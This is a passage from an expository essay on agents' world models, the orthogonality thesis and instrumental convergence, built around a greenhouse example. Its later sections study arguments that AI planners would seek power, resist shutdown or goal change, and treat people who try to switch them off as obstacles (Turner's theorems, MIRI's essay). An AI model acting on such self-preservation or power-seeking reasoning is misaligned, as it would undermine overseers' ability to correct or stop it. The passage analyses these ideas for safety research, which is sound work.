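Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem would apply even to a lookup table with good enough entries.

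The result still matters, because whoever printed the card must have experimented with heaters, copied someone who had, or found the right numbers by luck. A card that covered every change an experimenter could make would also be far too long to print. A very adaptable system therefore probably uses causal information flexibly, but the theorems do not prove that it does.

A more serious objection is that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. The flag example is a bet about a frequency, and an agent that does well on every such bet must, unsurprisingly, have the frequencies somewhere in its policy. Richens and colleagues can reply that the goals are simple and that they assume only competence, which anyone can measure from outside the agent. Their proof also requires only about as many goals as the maximum depth, far fewer than appear in the theorem.

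No real agent has low regret after every possible change to every variable, or does well at every goal of a given depth, and most succeed only in a limited range of situations. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that adapts to fewer changes would reveal a less complete causal model. This is plausible, but an agent that copes with only a few changes might need very little causal knowledge, and the theorem does not establish how much.

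An agent can also have a model that these procedures miss. A grower might understand the heater perfectly but do badly at many goals because of arithmetic mistakes in planning. A grower with false beliefs might also do badly. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally by the standards of its own model, their procedure will recover that model, even if the model is wrong. But this version of the result assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove that one exists.

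### Success without planning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. On his view, intelligent behaviour can emerge from an agent's continual sensing and acting, without an explicit representation of the world. "Model-free" reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn rewards but not what else they lead to, seems to support him. Lange and Kording call it a prime example of how adaptive behaviour can arise without an explicit internal model. They add that many organisms thrive with little ability to form such models or reason with them.

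Habits that people learn from one another are a further example. Suppose each grower in a village copies whichever neighbour lost the fewest trays last winter. After several winters, everyone turns on the heating when there is frost. Nobody has compared the results of different actions, and perhaps nobody could say why the habit works.

The habit fails if the village buys new heaters that, like the rewired one, chill the greenhouse, because the growers will keep switching them on in every frost. Copying will correct this only if some grower happens to leave a heater off and the others notice. The village can adapt, but only after losing many trays. The theorems concern agents that adapt without this kind of practice.

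The same reply applies to evolution and model-free training, which also work by trial and error. They can produce excellent behaviour in conditions that recur often enough for mistakes to be corrected. A world model is most useful when mistakes would do too much harm for an agent to learn by making them. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have evolved world models for this reason, since an animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. They offer this as an alternative to theories that scarce resources or complex societies drove the evolution of these abilities, but they present no biological evidence for it.

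Another reply is that "model-free" describes how a system was trained, not what it contains afterwards. A network that learned only from rewards may have developed a world model because the model helped it earn them. Richens and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thomas Bush and others as evidence that model-free agents may even develop planning on their own. So success after model-free training does not by itself show that a system succeeded without a model.

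Even people, who are generalists and benefit from planning, use approximate models. Lange and Kording stress that nobody can capture all the world's causal workings in a single model, and that people often build a rough new one for the situation they are in. A grower needs to know that heat protects seedlings from frost, but not how ice forms in plant cells. This fits the theorems, in which an agent with some regret needs only an approximate model.

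In some environments, nobody can learn an accurate model. Richens and colleagues infer that no agent there can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, and that any agent will have to keep learning as it goes. An agent might still do well there with habits and frequent correction. The theorems don't rule out this kind of success, which Brooks described.

### Causal prediction in trained systems

Madapathi tested whether causal structure helps a program predict the results of its actions, comparing programs with and without such structure in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. Every program learned from the same 10,000 steps, and on about half of them the experimenter set one randomly chosen variable. The data therefore included real interventions, and no hidden factor influenced which action came next.

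The table gives their safety violations on the scale used earlier, from 0 for a planner that simulates the true system to 1 for one that ignores the effects of its actions.

| Test | Separate causal mechanisms | Best program without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, actions that set one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, actions that set two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, actions that set one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
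| 20 variables, actions that set two | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The difference in the top row could easily be chance, since the causal program was safer in only eight of 15 matched comparisons. It did better with actions that set two variables at once. The best rivals reached their goals almost as often, in about 73% of episodes with 10 variables, where the maximum possible was 75%. In these systems, causal structure seems to have mattered more for avoiding unwanted side effects than for getting the intended result.

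Much of the rivals' difficulty came from a simpler problem. They treated an action as one more input and often failed to learn that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. Madapathi corrected this by writing the new value directly into each prediction. For actions that set two variables, one rival's score then fell from 0.55 to 0.37. The correction also helped a causal program that had to learn its own variables, lowering its score from 0.73 to 0.28, level with the best rival. Information about which variables an action sets therefore helped a great deal, even in a program that had no causal graph.

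A claim that Madapathi withdrew shows the risk of inferring a causal model from success. The claim was that the causal program had reduced safety violations by a factor of 36, but Madapathi later found that the program had learned an empty causal graph in every run. The test only measured whether a program had learned that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, using values outside the range seen in training. The program could pass without having learned how any variable affected any other.

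Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study agents that use language models to operate several connected services, such as a shop's payments and deliveries. If payment updates usually come before shipments in the records, a model can learn this pattern perfectly and still mispredict what happens when the agent itself changes a payment. Song and Cai prove that hidden common causes can produce an error that more records of the same kind will not remove.

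In the greenhouse, survival with the heater off is estimated at 0.83 from records that omit the weather, but keeping the heater off actually gives 0.55. This error adds 0.28², or about 0.08, to the average squared error of the prediction. In a chain of services, such an error can grow, shrink or cancel out as it passes from one service to the next.

Their remedy is to watch how each service responds when the agent acts on another, and to build a causal graph from the responses. They also calculate how many trials this takes. Suppose there are 20 real links, each trial has a 50% chance of including the relevant action, and the response is detectable 80% of the time. Then 15 trials per link give at least a 95% chance of finding every link. They assume that the trials are independent, and they account only for the risk of missing real links, not of adding false ones.

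Song and Cai report that causal structure improved planning most clearly in tasks with structured tools, where links between services determine which actions are possible. In dialogue and storytelling tasks, causal structure helped when the agent received it in a form it could use when choosing an action. Because the agent is given the causal model in these experiments, they can show that such a model is useful, but not that a language model forms one by itself.

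Researchers can test whether a network has formed a model and uses it by altering what seems to be the model and checking whether the network's output changes to match. Kenneth Li and others did this in 2022 with a network they had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. As Richens and Everitt describe it, the network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers changed that representation, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

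This is better evidence of a working internal model than success at the game would be, because the predictions might not have changed. But the representation describes the current board, not what would follow from each move, and the network was predicting legal moves rather than trying to win. To show planning, researchers would need a network that chooses actions. They would then need to alter its predicted result for one action and find that its choice changed to match, as with the grower in plaster.

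## Why skill at planning could serve any goal

The neighbour who wants the seedlings dead can use the same facts as the grower who wants them alive. The orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictured intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point.

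Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an agent could be very intelligent and have no sense of what is worth wanting. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

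### One table of facts, three goals

Suppose the tank is full and three people care what happens to the seedlings in the greenhouse. The grower wants them to live and gets fuel free. A tenant also wants them to live but pays 0.1 for each heated night. The neighbour wants them dead.

| Plan | Survival | Nights heated | Grower's score | Tenant's score | Neighbour's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
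| Always heat | 0.875 | All | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.125 |
| Heat only in frost | 0.85 | Half | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Heat only on mild nights | 0.575 | Half | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| Never heat | 0.55 | None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The grower should always heat, the tenant should heat only in frost, and the neighbour should never heat. Only the scoring rule differs: survival for the grower, survival minus the cost of fuel for the tenant, and one minus survival for the neighbour. A programmer could turn the grower's planning program into the neighbour's by changing only that rule.

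All this requires is that plans can be effective in Cartwright's "pre-utility" sense, whatever anyone wants, and perspectivalists accept that too.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's entry on the thesis in Arbital argues for it using an agent that wants only paperclips. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. "How many paperclips would result from this policy?" is a question of fact.
2. "Which policy would result in a lot of paperclips?" is also a question of fact.
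3. An agent can answer questions of fact from observations and other facts, without deciding what is good or what anyone ought to do.
4. These questions are manageable, since people could answer them if aliens paid them to make paperclips.
5. Everything the agent has to think about in order to make paperclips, including what to study and whether to modify itself, comes down to questions like these.
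6. A physical system could answer the questions and carry out a policy that scores well, without needing any further reason to make paperclips.
7. None of this depends on anything special about paperclips, so it applies to any other manageable goal.

Step 3 draws on David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality tend to move from what is to what ought to be without explanation. "The sun is shining" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" unless we add something like "it is good to get some sun". Philosophers still argue about whether an "ought" can follow from an "is" alone. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that we can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether we ought to go outside.

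Hume also wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Arbital's modern version of this point is that an agent with this preference could still accurately predict which actions would destroy the world.

Yudkowsky prefers to say that the paperclip agent has no opinion about what is good, rather than that it has a rival morality in which paperclips are good. The second description raises the question of why such an intelligent agent doesn't notice that its morality is less justified than ours. On his account, the agent works out how many paperclips each policy would produce and acts on the answer. Similarly, if the neighbour's program recommends leaving the heater off, this is evidence that cold kills seedlings, but not about whether they ought to die. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't imply that all moralities are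 equally justified.

### Weak and strong versions

The weak thesis is that for any manageable goal, some possible agent pursues it effectively. The word "manageable" rules out contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong thesis adds that the agent need not be unusually complicated, inefficient or unaware of its own workings. Pursuing the goal for its own sake would be no harder than pursuing it for a large enough payment.

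The weak thesis holds if the questions are factual and some system, however wasteful, could answer them and act on the answers. Theorists can already write formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that work with any utility function, and Arbital treats these as clear examples. The thesis does not require that every design can have every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent with limited computing time, can only have goals about its sensory input, such as a reward signal.

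The strong thesis depends heavily on steps 4 and 5. Yudkowsky says it would be contradicted if a paperclip agent had more trouble than other agents in keeping its goal or designing a successor that shared it. He rules out saving the thesis by counting this trouble as part of the difficulty of making paperclips.

He argues that an agent has a reason to keep whatever goal it has. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders. If a pill would make the grower want the seedlings dead, the grower can predict that the plan of taking it would reduce their survival from 0.875 to 0.55. A planner would therefore try to keep its goal, though it might not succeed.

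### Deciding what to find out

The main gap in the argument is in step 5. Arbital concedes that an efficient agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and that this seems to require ranking them. If that ranking required judging which knowledge is worth having, planning would involve more than answering factual questions.

In the greenhouse, the ranking can come from the planner's goal. The grower always heats and the neighbour never does, so neither gains from reading the thermometer. Without the thermometer, the tenant's best plan is to heat every night, which is worth 0.775. With it, the tenant can heat only in frost, which is worth 0.80, so the reading is worth up to 0.025 a night to the tenant. How much the reading would add to the tenant's score is also a factual question, and the tenant can answer it from the table.

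But the value of most research is harder to calculate. A grower who studies how plant cells freeze can't know in advance whether the work will save any plants. An agent that enjoys knowledge for its own sake might therefore learn more, and eventually plan better, than one that cares only about paperclips.

Yudkowsky replies that anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips. A sufficiently capable paperclip agent would know about that policy too and would "do science research (for now)". He says this argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that plans for most goals share certain steps, such as learning how the world works.

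This reply explains why the paperclip agent would do research, but not how efficiently it would do it. The agent has to work out that curiosity is useful for making paperclips, while a curious agent can start investigating at once. This extra reasoning may be tiny, since the agent could reach the conclusion once and then follow it as a rule. But the strong thesis is true only if the extra reasoning is tiny, and the distinction between facts and values gives no reason to think it is.

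In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the problem is much worse, because an intelligence without built-in values would face the frame problem, which he describes as an explosion in the number of possibilities it has to consider. Living things avoid this through what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without having to work out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen thinks that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, and that this helps them focus on what is relevant.

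Heylighen is surely right that no planner can check every possibility, but a shortcut for ignoring irrelevant ones need not favour any particular goal. The rule "pay attention to whatever affects the temperature" helps the grower and the neighbour equally. The bitter taste that protects the animal would also help a poisoner choose a berry. Heylighen's argument counts against planners that have only a utility function and an exhaustive search, but it doesn't show that useful shortcuts must come with human values.

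### Whether moral knowledge would change the goal

If there are moral truths, perhaps an intelligent enough agent would discover them and want to act on them. Arbital calls one form of this view "universalist moral internalism". It holds that, by definition, what is right motivates any being that understands it. If this is true and the neighbour ought to spare the seedlings, a neighbour who fully understood that obligation would want to spare them. This view contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

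A commenter on the entry pointed out that philosophers usually mean something weaker by "internalism", namely that someone who judges an action to be right must be at least slightly motivated to do it. The paperclip agent is not a counterexample to this claim, because it does not have to make any moral judgements.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also lack some ability needed to understand morality fully and still be excellent at choosing means to its ends.

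Bostrom takes a similar approach to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because he could still be very good at prediction and planning.

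The important question is whether an agent that morality does not move would be less capable. One could object that Bostrom wins by defining intelligence narrowly, which would be a fair complaint if the dispute were about the word "intelligent". To outwit the grower, the neighbour may need to know that the grower feels obliged to check the tank at bedtime, but the neighbour can know this without feeling any obligation. For the objection to work, being unmoved by moral truths would have to make an agent worse at predicting or planning something else, and it is hard to see what that would be.

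Another version of the objection is that an agent clever enough to discover advanced mathematics would discover moral truths in the same way. That may be true, but a discovery changes what a planning program does only if the program's choice depends on it. In the greenhouse program, the choice depends on the score, and no moral discovery would change the score from "one minus survival" to "survival". A universalist internalist can reply that such a simple program doesn't understand morality, but would then have to explain why no more powerful program of the same kind could understand it either.

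### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

One argument for the orthogonality thesis on Arbital is that the number of possible minds is enormous. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, so "some mind wants only paperclips" has a great many chances to be true. This argument might prove too much, because it applies equally to "some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5". Yudkowsky accepts that someone who doubts the thesis could reasonably conclude from the argument only that such minds exist, perhaps with serious defects.

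The argument from factual questions avoids this problem, because a false belief can defeat an agent's own purposes. Suppose the grower mistakenly thinks that 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.04 and makes no other errors. Always heating then appears to be worth 0.515, heating only in frost 0.49, never heating 0.55 and heating only on mild nights 0.575. So the grower will heat only on mild nights and lose 30 more trays in every hundred than necessary. The neighbour's goal causes no such error, because never heating gets the neighbour the best available score by the neighbour's own standard.

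Anton Geraschenko makes a related objection in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonality*, a comment on the entry. An agent with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, might pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, so its preferences limit how powerful it can become. Geraschenko suspects that intelligence may rule out other goals in ways nobody has yet discovered. He compares minds to whole numbers, of which there are infinitely many, though none has two different prime factorisations.

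Geraschenko also warns that the thesis is empty if "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent could have, because it is then true by definition. Yudkowsky answers that the later arguments, such as the one about Gandhi's pill, do not support circular preferences, and that his conclusions from the thesis hold even if such preferences are excluded. This is a good defence of paperclips as a possible goal, but it does not settle Geraschenko's more general point that there may be further restrictions.

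### Whether some goals cost more to pursue

In comments under the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned how efficient agents with arbitrary goals would be. Yudkowsky had suggested that the thesis would be true if a paperclip agent's thinking were about 95% as efficient as that of any other agent with the same resources, and he was 99% confident in the thesis. Christiano considered this far too confident, and would call the thesis only "very likely" even if 50% efficiency were enough.

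Christiano thinks the best argument for the thesis is that it probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power, but we can't infer anything about efficiency from this. As of early 2017, the latest designs for agents that can reason about and preserve their own goals took time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, one of size 5 takes about four billion steps, and one of size 10 takes a number of steps with 309 digits. Perhaps only designs with certain goals could ever become efficient.

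He suggests several ways this could happen:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread at the expense of its overall goal. Suppressing them takes effort. An agent that only wanted to expand its own influence might be able to save some of that effort.
- The most useful algorithms may naturally optimise what an agent senses. Directing them towards something in the outside world might use up a fixed share of its resources.
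- An agent's goal may have to influence even fairly small parts of its thinking. A complicated goal would then cost more to pursue than a simple one.

If some goals turn out to be inefficient to pursue, Christiano thinks human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips. He also roughly estimates how much a disadvantage would matter in a race between two projects. If each project's productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap has about a 48% chance of finishing first, and one that is half as efficient as its rival has about a 24% chance.

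Jessica Taylor challenges the strong thesis more directly in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She takes it to mean that

length of the agent's code ≈ length of the code for its intelligence + length of the code for its goal + a constant.

The greenhouse program fits this formula, since changing the goal changes only one short line. But Taylor argues that more complicated agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. One reason is that an agent states its goal in terms of its current picture of the world, which changes as it learns. Suppose the grower wants the seedlings alive in the morning and then discovers that a laboratory can grow new plants from a few cells of a frozen one. The old scoring rule doesn't specify whether a frozen tray counts as alive, and learning more about cells may not help the grower decide how to extend it.

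This seems the best objection to step 5, because the grower has to revise the goal as well as answer questions about it. How serious the objection is depends on how much freedom the revision leaves. A grower who decides that frozen trays count as alive still wants something very different from what the neighbour wants.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. For example, the grower who valued trays twice as much but thought heating half as effective made the same choices. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so Taylor infers that it probably affects values too. She considers this argument weaker than some of her others. An observer may be unable to separate beliefs from values by watching choices, but the agent may still store them separately. A weather forecast could then change the grower's estimate of frost without changing how much the grower cares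 about the seedlings.

Taylor thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but that it does not lead all intelligent agents to the same values.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The table shows that the neighbour could kill the seedlings as skilfully as the grower could save them, but not how many neighbours want to. The orthogonality thesis likewise leaves open how likely any goal is in a system that someone actually builds. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes only that making an AI system very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

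*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer from this possibility that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. That much bolder claim would need evidence about how people build AI systems. If developers select systems for being helpful, for example, the most capable ones could also tend to be helpful, even though equally capable paperclip agents are possible. The selection could also fail, and the orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence would not automatically correct the result.

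A forum debate in 2026 was largely about this distinction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay by lumpenspace, accepts that paperclip agents are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. It argues that such agents would tend to lose to rivals. As a paperclip agent learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. It would also have to reject changes to itself that made it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Agents that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither problem, so competition would favour them.

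Defenders of the thesis replied that it concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and nobody claims that competition favours all goals equally. This answers much of the essay. But if reinterpreting "paperclip" took a lot of effort, that would still count against the strong thesis, because the agent would need to make that effort even with no rivals. The essay doesn't estimate how much effort it would take. A reflective agent also need not give up its goal on noticing that the goal was an accident of training, although the essay suggests it would. People know that evolution shaped their love for their children, and they still love them.

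According to the essay, the central difficulty is that one system might defeat all its rivals before competition had time to take effect. lumpenspace answers that a permanent winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unfamiliar threats, and that intelligence would help with all of these. But an agent whose goal is to make paperclips could become more intelligent for those reasons and keep the same goal.

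lumpenspace also lists evidence that would count against the essay. One example is AI models that keep their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another is agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence in complex environments. Researchers would have to look for such evidence in actual systems, since the argument from factual questions doesn't predict which goals those systems will have.

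## Whether plans for different goals share steps

Planners with very different goals might still take many of the same steps. In an example from Arbital, we land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We couldn't tell what it was for, but we would infer that some intelligence had built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently is useful for many purposes.

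To make the idea of instrumental convergence precise, let X be a class of policies, such as all those that gather more resources. Arbital calls X convergent if, for most goals that one could describe briefly, the best policy belongs to X:

the policy π with the highest E[U | do(π)] is in X, for most utility functions U,

where E[U | do(π)] is the expected utility of carrying out π. To give "most" a meaning, Arbital suggests taking every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a utility function, and discarding those that would be too hard to compute or to plan for. X is convergent if at least 90% of the rest favour it. The 90% is arbitrary, and since nobody can run this count, the judgement rests on intuition.

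An agent doesn't need a separate drive to take a convergent step. Plane passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there, not because they enjoy buying tickets. In the same way, a paperclip maker can gather steel without valuing steel. It will also stop when gathering no longer helps, much as a chess program that usually protects its pawns will sacrifice one to reach checkmate.

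To be convergent, a step must be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 flight to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but so would a $400 one. For the same reason, Arbital doesn't count trading fairly with people as convergent. A paperclip maker might do better by trading than by sitting idle, but if it could make far more paperclips by taking everything, that would be its best policy.

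According to Arbital, a goal favours using all the available energy if, for every plan, some other plan uses one more joule and does slightly better. This could hold even for an agent that only wants a button to stay pressed, since a bigger fortress around the button would raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. It doesn't hold if the agent can fully achieve its goal with limited effort and also prefers to disturb the world as little as possible. Similarly, someone who treasures a particular oak tree has a reason not to use it for wood. Arbital presents convergence as a default with exceptions that someone would have to build deliberately.

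### Filling the tank

The greenhouse has a step of this kind. Filling the tank leaves both of the night's options open, while leaving it empty removes one. Suppose filling it costs nothing, and compare the best that four people can do:

| Person | Goal | Best score with a full tank | Best score with an empty tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower | Living seedlings | 0.875 | 0.55 |
| Tenant | Living seedlings, with fuel at 0.1 per heated night | 0.80 | 0.55 |
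| Lodger | A heated place to sleep | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour | Dead seedlings | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Three of them gain from a full tank and nobody loses, because the neighbour can leave the switch off. Turning on the heater, however, helps some goals and harms their opposites, because for every utility function that prefers living seedlings to dead ones, there is another with the two scores swapped.

The neighbour is indifferent only if no one else will touch the switch. If the grower will turn on the heater at bedtime, a full tank lowers the neighbour's score to 0.125, so the neighbour should leave the tank empty. An option that one agent keeps open may also be open to others, so an agent with rivals sometimes does better by removing options than by preserving them.

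### Counting what lies behind each door

In a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems about keeping options open. A choice between two doors illustrates the core of their argument. One door leads to a hall with three possible end states, and the other leads to a hall with one. An agent picks a door, cannot come back, and wants to finish in the state it values most.

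Suppose that the values of the four states come independently from the same distribution, without ties. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are behind the first door, so the best state is there with probability 3/4. Counting arrangements gives the same fraction for any four different values. There are 24 ways to assign the values to the states, and the highest value lands behind the first door in 18 of them and on the lone state in the other six.

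Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the full theorems. The agent moves among finitely many states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. Each further step into the future counts for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is then

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s, and R(s) is the reward at s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the future. The average is over the goals the agent might have. In the hall with three end states, an agent that moves to the best one and stays there collects γ/(1 − γ) times that state's value in future reward. The fractions cancel, so the hall's power is the average value of the best of three states. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, this is 0.75, and the other hall's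 power is 0.5.

One theorem is that a state s has at least as much power as another state s′ under most rearrangements of the rewards if the futures available from s include a relabelled copy of those available from s′. A companion theorem covers choices like the one between the doors. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't otherwise reach, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other. Entering the larger region is then optimal under at least as many rearrangements as entering the smaller one.

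Turner and colleagues applied this to shutdown. In their models, an agent that shuts down enters a state it can never leave, like the hall with one end state, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### What the theorems assume

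The 3/4 depends on treating the four states alike. Suppose designers have made the lone state more attractive, so that its value is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, while the other three are still uniform between 0 and 1. The lone state is certain to be best if its value is above 1, which happens half the time. Counting the cases below 1 as well, its chance of being the best is

0.5 + ∫ x³ dx from 0.5 to 1 ≈ 0.73,

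because x³ is the chance that all three rivals fall below x. The agent will now usually choose the second door. The theorem remains true, since three quarters of the arrangements of any four values still favour the first door. But the designers have made the remaining quarter much more likely, and the theorem puts no probabilities on arrangements.

The 2021 theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed that this assumption matters less than it seems, because the argument only requires that changing the agent's goal redirects its choice. An agent that picks at random among all states scoring above some threshold will also end up behind the first door three times out of four, and so will an agent that always picks the worst state. Any rule that depends only on the states' scores gives the same result, because it doesn't otherwise distinguish between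 the states.

Some ways of choosing don't have this property. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the doors will use each one half the time. A program that imitates people will do what people do, whatever utility function we have in mind for it. A program that learns may also fail to adjust when its goal changes. If only two of a trillion possible actions lead to some outcome, a program that learns by trying a hundred of them will almost certainly miss it, however large the reward. Turner compares choosing actions at random with choosing a goal at random. In Pac-Man, a player who makes random moves is soon eaten, but one who picks a random ending and tries to reach it will usually have to survive the first level.

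### The claim that the plans themselves are dangerous

Another argument tries to avoid any assumption about the agent. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, imagined drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some technological feat beyond present human ability, such as running a working copy of a human brain quickly on a computer. Bensinger claimed that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone. He thinks the danger comes from the task, since nobody hostile wrote the plans and no agent with goals chose among them.

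*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) paraphrases a conversation in which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a version of the argument. Suppose someone builds an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and asks it for plans to cure cancer. There are an enormous number of possible plans, and most don't work. Wentworth argues that most working plans involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values. A short description can specify a process that pursues a goal effectively, but specifying what people care about takes a great deal of detail. For instance, if a plan were harmless only when 20 independent yes-or-no details came out right, about one working plan in a million would be harmless.

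Raemon argues that reading the plans first and rejecting the bad ones may not work, because people might not be able to tell which are bad and would have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

*The Problem* is a 2025 essay, written mostly by Bensinger, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It counts goals and end states, whereas the earlier argument counted plans. The essay contends that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because obstacles keep arising and the solver has to keep finding ways around them. To a system moving a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is anyone who tries to switch the system off or change its goal. MIRI adds that most of the world states such a system might aim for would not support human life.

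### Turner's reply

Turner answered the version about plans in an essay that separates two similarly worded claims. Instrumental convergence is about most *goals*. Whatever an agent wants, it will probably find certain steps useful. Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is about most *plans* that achieve one hard goal. Turner argues that both claims depend on how the agent selects its plans. He calls this the agent's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it computes its next action. He does not argue that powerful AI would be safe.

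He grants that reality limits which plans can work. In his example, a man has a few minutes in a hallway with a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other. No plan will get the man both fruits, however he thinks and whatever he wants, but the hallway doesn't determine which fruit he eats.

A system that refuses harmful plans may succeed less often than one that cares only about success. The difference in their chances of success is called the alignment tax, and its size also depends on reality. If a task has no harmless solution, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, anyone who succeeds at it does harm, and the danger is in the task itself. If harmless solutions are just as good and as easy to find, any danger comes from how the system chooses. Between these extremes, reality determines the size of the tax, and the system's way of choosing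 determines whether it accepts a lower chance of success to avoid harm.

Bensinger's thought experiment involves drawing written plans at random, weighted by length, and keeping one that works. This is itself a way of selecting plans. A system that disliked lying would select differently, and so would one that hated people. To predict what an AI system will do from a random draw, we have to assume that the system selects plans in much the same way.

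The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters and where Turner's reply is weaker. It gives the chance of ending up with a harmful plan when 90 of 100 working plans are harmful, and when 999,999 of every million are.

| How the system chooses among working plans | 90 in 100 harmful | All but one in a million harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 90% | 99.9999% |
| Each harmless plan 20 times as likely as each harmful one | 31% | 99.998% |
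| Rejects 99% of harmful plans, then picks at random | 8% | 99.99% |
| Rejects every harmful plan | 0% | 0% |

The 31% is 90/(90 + 10 × 20). Reality is the same within each column, yet the risk ranges from near certainty to nothing, as Turner says. But if harmless plans are as rare as in the last column, a strong preference for them hardly helps, and neither does a filter that catches 99% of the harmful ones. Only a filter with almost no errors would make the system safe. The proportion of harmful plans can therefore greatly affect the risk, even though it doesn't determine it.

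Turner says a weaker conjecture might still be true: optimising hard for success may by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. This is a claim about what certain kinds of training produce, so evidence about training could count for or against it.

The table also assumes that the system considers every working plan before rejecting any, but no real planner could do this because there are too many. A doctor looking for a cancer treatment starts from familiar methods and varies them, rather than listing every scheme that would work, including those that involve killing people, and then rejecting most of them. If an AI system also built its plans from familiar methods, the share of harmful plans among all plans that could be written would be a poor guide to the plans it was likely to think of. The share would matter more for a system that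 searched widely and had learned to value only success.

### Why the argument fails for chess

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess, through writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without endangering anyone. Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. Some difference between the tasks must therefore determine whether the argument works, and the argument doesn't identify that difference.

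The commenter DaemonicSigil suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Chess is isolated from the world, and so is even very difficult pure mathematics. Building a company in a competitive industry requires outwitting people, and a system that can outwit competitors might notice that it could outwit its creators. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted nobody knows the threshold.

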